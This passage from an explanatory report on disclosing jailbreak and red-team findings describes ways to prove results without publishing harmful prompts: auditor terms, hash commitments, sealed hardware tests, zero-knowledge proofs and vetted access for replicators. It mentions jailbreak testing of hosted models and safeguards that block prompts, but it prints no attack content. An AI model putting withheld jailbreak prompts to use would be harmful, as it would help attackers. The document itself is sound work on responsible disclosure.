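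Two other terms made the veto less dangerous. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why. An author who insists on a veto over an audit should at least accept the same terms. The report on the OpenAI incident has a similar notice that OpenAI redacted no information important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers must trust the investigators' judgment of what was important, but they know that redactions took place.

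An auditor must also be free to say that someone refused to provide evidence. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, but it printed the whole checklist, so readers can see what it asked. It also stated that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

An auditor of a prompt protocol can publish a list of every item requested, marked as received, received in part or refused, with the reason for each refusal. The list needn't reveal any prompts. An auditor whose contract forbids publishing the list should turn the job down, because readers who see no mention of missing evidence will assume the auditor saw everything.

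## Proving a result without publishing the prompts

Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor. Some technical tools can reduce the need for that trust, but each proves only part of what an author claims about a result whose prompts are hidden.

The full claim has four parts: the author had a certain text on a certain date, the author tested that same text, the test gave the stated result, and other people would get a similar result. A cryptographic commitment proves the date. A sealed test, which runs the prompts on the model inside protected hardware, shows that a particular text got a particular score. A zero-knowledge proof can show this mathematically, by proving that a computation is correct while hiding some of its inputs. To find out whether other people get a similar result, the author usually has to let some of them try, under rules that keep the prompts from spreading.

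### Committing to a prompt

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. With a good function, such as the public standard SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

An author can use a hash to commit to a protocol without showing it:

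1. Put the final protocol in one file, including the instructions, their order, the settings and the scoring rule.
2. Have a computer generate a random value of 256 bits, which takes 64 characters to write out.
3. Join the random value to the file and hash the two together. If r is the random value and m is the file, the commitment is c = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. Publish c in a place where the author can't change or backdate it, such as a public log that somebody else runs.
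5. Later, reveal r and m. Anyone can hash them and check that the result is c.

Without the random value, a reader could guess the prompt and check the guess. Suppose a paper prints all of a prompt except two ordinary words, each of which could be any of 100,000 words. That leaves 10 billion possible prompts, and a computer that tries 10 million hashes a second could try them all in less than 17 minutes. With the random value, the reader would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The author should fix the length of r in advance so that it is clear later where the random value ends and the prompt begins.

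The author must keep both r and an exact copy of the file. If a text editor silently changes the line endings, the check will fail even for an honest author.

The author can show r and m privately to an auditor instead of revealing the text to everyone. The auditor hashes them and confirms that the hash matches the published code. Readers then know that the auditor examined the text the author had committed to, even if the prompts are never published.

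A commitment doesn't show that the prompt works or that the author chose honestly which prompts to reveal. Suppose an author commits to 20 useless protocols, and each has a 5% chance of passing the author's test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the author can then reveal only that one. Before running any tests, the author can prevent this by committing to a single file that contains all 20 protocols and the rule for judging them.

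### Anthropic's commitments to unfixed flaws

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for software flaws. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe few of them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, because more than 99% had no fix yet. For some of the others, they published SHA-3 hashes of documents that describe the flaw or contain the attack. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, so a flaw that Anthropic hasn't reported yet has no deadline.

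Carlini and colleagues write that a commitment shows only that they had certain files on that day, and that the files "could be empty". They attribute both the secrecy of the files and their inability to change them later to pre-image resistance, the difficulty of finding a file that produces a given hash. SHA-3 has this property, but their inability to swap in another document strictly depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, which SHA-3 also has.

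The hashes also can't show whether the chosen flaws are typical. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" around the announcement. Carlini and colleagues give some of the missing context for one of them, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Readers could not have learned about the other 999 runs from a hash of the successful report alone.

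Anthropic has since built a public ledger of commitments. Its dashboard listed 7,349 of them by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the file behind the hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the file contains the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash. If an outside security firm later revises its rating, the page shows both versions, so readers can see when a flaw was less serious than first claimed.

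Each file also contains a separate hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic can therefore publish the report and keep the code private, but it cannot change the code unnoticed. A prompt author could do the same by hashing the prompts, the scoring rule and the model's replies separately, each with its own random value. The author could then reveal the scoring rule on publication day, the prompts after a fix, and the replies only to an auditor.

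The dates on the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes "date committed" from its own records and says it can be earlier than the date the hash was computed or listed. To prove a date to a sceptic, an author needs a copy of the hash that someone else saved at the time.

The finding behind a published hash can also be wrong. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed all but 367. Anthropic sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers and warns that these may contain false positives. When Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash and date stay on the ledger, so outsiders can count the withdrawals, though not the flaws that Anthropic never listed.

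The hashes also don't guarantee that the totals are right. VulnCheck, a security company, compared an earlier version of the dashboard with the ledger and found 421 patched flaws in one and only 202 in the other. In another post, VulnCheck said that the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. By November Anthropic was publishing details of findings whose disclosure period had ended, but the dashboard's headline figures don't show whether it met every deadline.

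### Testing inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. A prompt author could take the auditor's place and keep the prompts hidden in the same way.

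The sealed area starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it. After both check the attestation, the developer encrypts the model and the author encrypts the prompts so that only the sealed area can read them. The program runs the test there and releases one overall score, along with a second attestation containing the hashes of the model, the test code, the prompts and the score. Both attestations go into a public log. Anyone who later uses a model inside similar hardware can check that it is the one that got the score.

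The log contains a hash of the test material, so the author should include the random value in this file too. The logged hash will match the one from the author's earlier commitment if the file is identical and the system hashes it separately, using the same hash function. Readers can then connect the text to both a date and a result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's downloadable model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the sealed area with an ordinary processor and with a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs such models. A token is a word or part of a word.

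| | Sealed area | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper reports that the sealed tests cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but its own prices work out to about 48 times. The lower figure is consistent with using an ordinary processor without any protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that sealed GPUs could reduce the overhead to about 5 times, but they had not tested this.

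Even the higher figure matters little for most prompt protocols. Fifty conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $2.90 and take 7½ hours in the sealed area, compared with 6 cents and 4 minutes on the GPU. Model size is a bigger problem. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Llama to fit it into the sealed area, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy. A jailbreak might also work better or worse on a compressed model. Their system can prove which original model the compressed copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. Protected GPUs existed when they wrote, but a sealed area couldn't span several of them, so the largest models wouldn't fit.

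Readers have to trust the company that made the hardware, because its key signs the attestations. Researchers have found several ways to attack this kind of hardware. Running the test on two manufacturers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely, because an attacker could read the prompts by breaking into either machine.

Somebody also has to check the test code, because an author could write a program that always reports 80% and the hardware would still attest to that score. In the original design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code beforehand. A prompt author could publish the code and hide only the prompts, as long as the scoring rule doesn't reveal them.

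Developers of hosted models may be reluctant to take part, especially if the result would embarrass them. A sealed test may also miss some of their safeguards. When Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's system blocked some of their prompts before the model could answer. A test of the model alone would have missed this blocking, so for a proper jailbreak test, the developer would also have to put its filters and system prompt in the sealed area.

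If the model is downloadable, the author can run the whole test without the developer's help. This is especially useful when no fix is possible and the prompts have to stay secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on protected hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a developer who wants to prove a model's score without revealing its parameters. The software converts the model into a long list of arithmetic steps, then creates a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. For each test question, the developer produces a proof that the answer came from a model with a particular hash, and anyone with the small key can check the proof.

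In the basic version of South and colleagues' system, the questions and answers are public and only the model is secret. A prompt author needs the reverse. South and colleagues say the system can hide questions and answers too, but that a score on an unknown test carries no information by itself. They suggest publishing a hash of the test set, so that readers can at least compare two models on the same questions, and adding separate proofs of facts about the set. An author might prove, for example, that the file contains 50 different prompts and that none is longer than 200 words. Proving that a prompt is a fair example of a dangerous request would be much harder.

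The proofs are also slow to make. The largest transformer that South and colleagues tested, the same general type of model that chat assistants use, had 250,000 parameters. The Llama model in the sealed test had 32,000 times as many. Even for the smaller model, one proof took about 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took less than 3 seconds.

Each token a language model writes needs its own proof, so proving a 100-token reply would take one machine just over three days, though several machines could share the work. The researchers say the system can't yet handle leading models. Their figures are from 2024, when other teams were already working on faster methods, so proofs probably take less time today.

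Researchers can save work by running the test normally and proving only some of the results afterwards. Suppose somebody reports 50 conversations and has invented 10 of them. If a sceptic picks 10 at random and asks for proofs, the chance of catching at least one invented conversation is about 92%. With 5 picks, it falls to about 69%. The check works only if the sceptic chooses after the results are final.

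Only someone with the model's parameters can make the proof. For a hosted model, that means the developer, who would have to use a great deal of computing power to prove that its own safeguards failed.

### Giving replicators controlled access

The tools so far can show that a test happened as described, but not that the author asked a sensible question or scored the answers well. Other researchers can judge both if they get the prompts and run their own tests.

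Zhu and colleagues outline an early version of such an arrangement for their BioDisclose prompts. Applicants should state the purpose of their research, the intended use, a plan for handling the data and their institutional affiliation. Approved users should agree not to share the material, use it to make a model more capable, or publish sensitive parts of it. Zhu and colleagues may also give each user only the material that the stated purpose requires.

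Whoever vets applications should do more than read the form. They can contact the applicant's institution through its public address, since anyone can fake an email signature, and ask who will be able to open the files. Affiliation is a convenient but crude test, because an independent researcher such as DeLeeuw might fail it. Such applicants could instead offer references from known researchers, or run their tests on a university's machines without taking a copy of the files.

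The smallest useful subset depends on what someone wants to check. BioDisclose has 24 scenarios, each with four kinds of prompt in five wordings, for a total of 480 prompts. Checking the automatic scorer may require only some of the replies and their labels, but checking a model's overall failure rate requires prompts from many scenarios. Using one wording of each kind of prompt for every scenario would take 96 prompts, a fifth of the set.

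This creates a conflict between good statistics and safety. Those 96 prompts would reveal all 24 harmful goals, while the 20 prompts from a single scenario would reveal only one but provide little evidence about the overall rate. A possible compromise is to release a random sample of scenarios and accept a less precise result. Someone other than the author should draw the sample, because the author might be tempted to pick the prompts that work best.

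A replicator can follow every instruction and still get a different result. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three things that others might reproduce: how the benchmark was built and scored, the statistics, and the behaviour of the systems. They control only the first two, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Replicators should therefore also see the dated records of the original test, which would help them tell whether the model has changed or the paper was wrong.

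Zhu and colleagues do not name anyone to hear appeals or to look after the material when they move on. Without an appeals process, authors can refuse their critics access and give caution as the reason. Appeals should go to someone who had no part in the first decision and who must answer by a deadline. Publishing the number of applications, refusals and appeals each year would let outsiders notice if no one is ever granted access.

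The custodian should be an organisation that can keep the material after the authors change jobs or lose interest. A Microsoft-led team that published research on protein design in *Science* in 2025 released its sensitive material in tiers through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation. An outside custodian also has less reason than the authors to fear a failed replication. Few teams that write prompt protocols will have a specialist organisation to turn to, but a university's data service could do the job under a written agreement. The agreement should say who decides on applications, who pays for storage, what would make the material safe to publish, and who takes over if the service closes. The custodian also needs the random value used in any commitment, because without it nobody can check that the stored text is the original.

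### Choosing between the tools

| Tool | What it can prove | Whom readers must trust | Reported or likely cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The author had this text by a certain date | Whoever keeps the dated copy of the hash | Almost nothing | The author reveals only the successes, or never reveals anything |
| Sealed test | These prompts got this score on this model | The hardware maker and whoever checked the test code | About 48 times the GPU cost in the 2025 prototype | Someone breaks into the hardware, or the test leaves out the developer's filters |
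| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without special hardware | Whoever checked the proof software and the scoring rule | About 46 minutes per token for a tiny model in 2024 | The model is too large, or nobody knows what the hidden test measured |
| Controlled access | Other researchers get a similar result | The custodian and every approved user | Staff time for as long as the material stays restricted | A user leaks the prompts, or the custodian refuses critics |

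A commitment takes so little effort that almost any author who withholds a prompt should make one. The researcher with the cooking assistant could publish a hash of her prompts on 3 November, the day she reports the flaw, and attackers would learn nothing about the prompts from it. If an auditor later checks the text they test against the hash, she can't swap in a better version unnoticed.

Her assistant is a hosted model, so she would need its developer's help for a sealed test or a zero-knowledge proof. An ordinary audit under an NDA would be easier to arrange. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, she can publish the prompts and the random value for anyone to check. If the developer doesn't fix it, she can leave both with her university's data office, which already holds her transcripts, and let the office decide who may see them.
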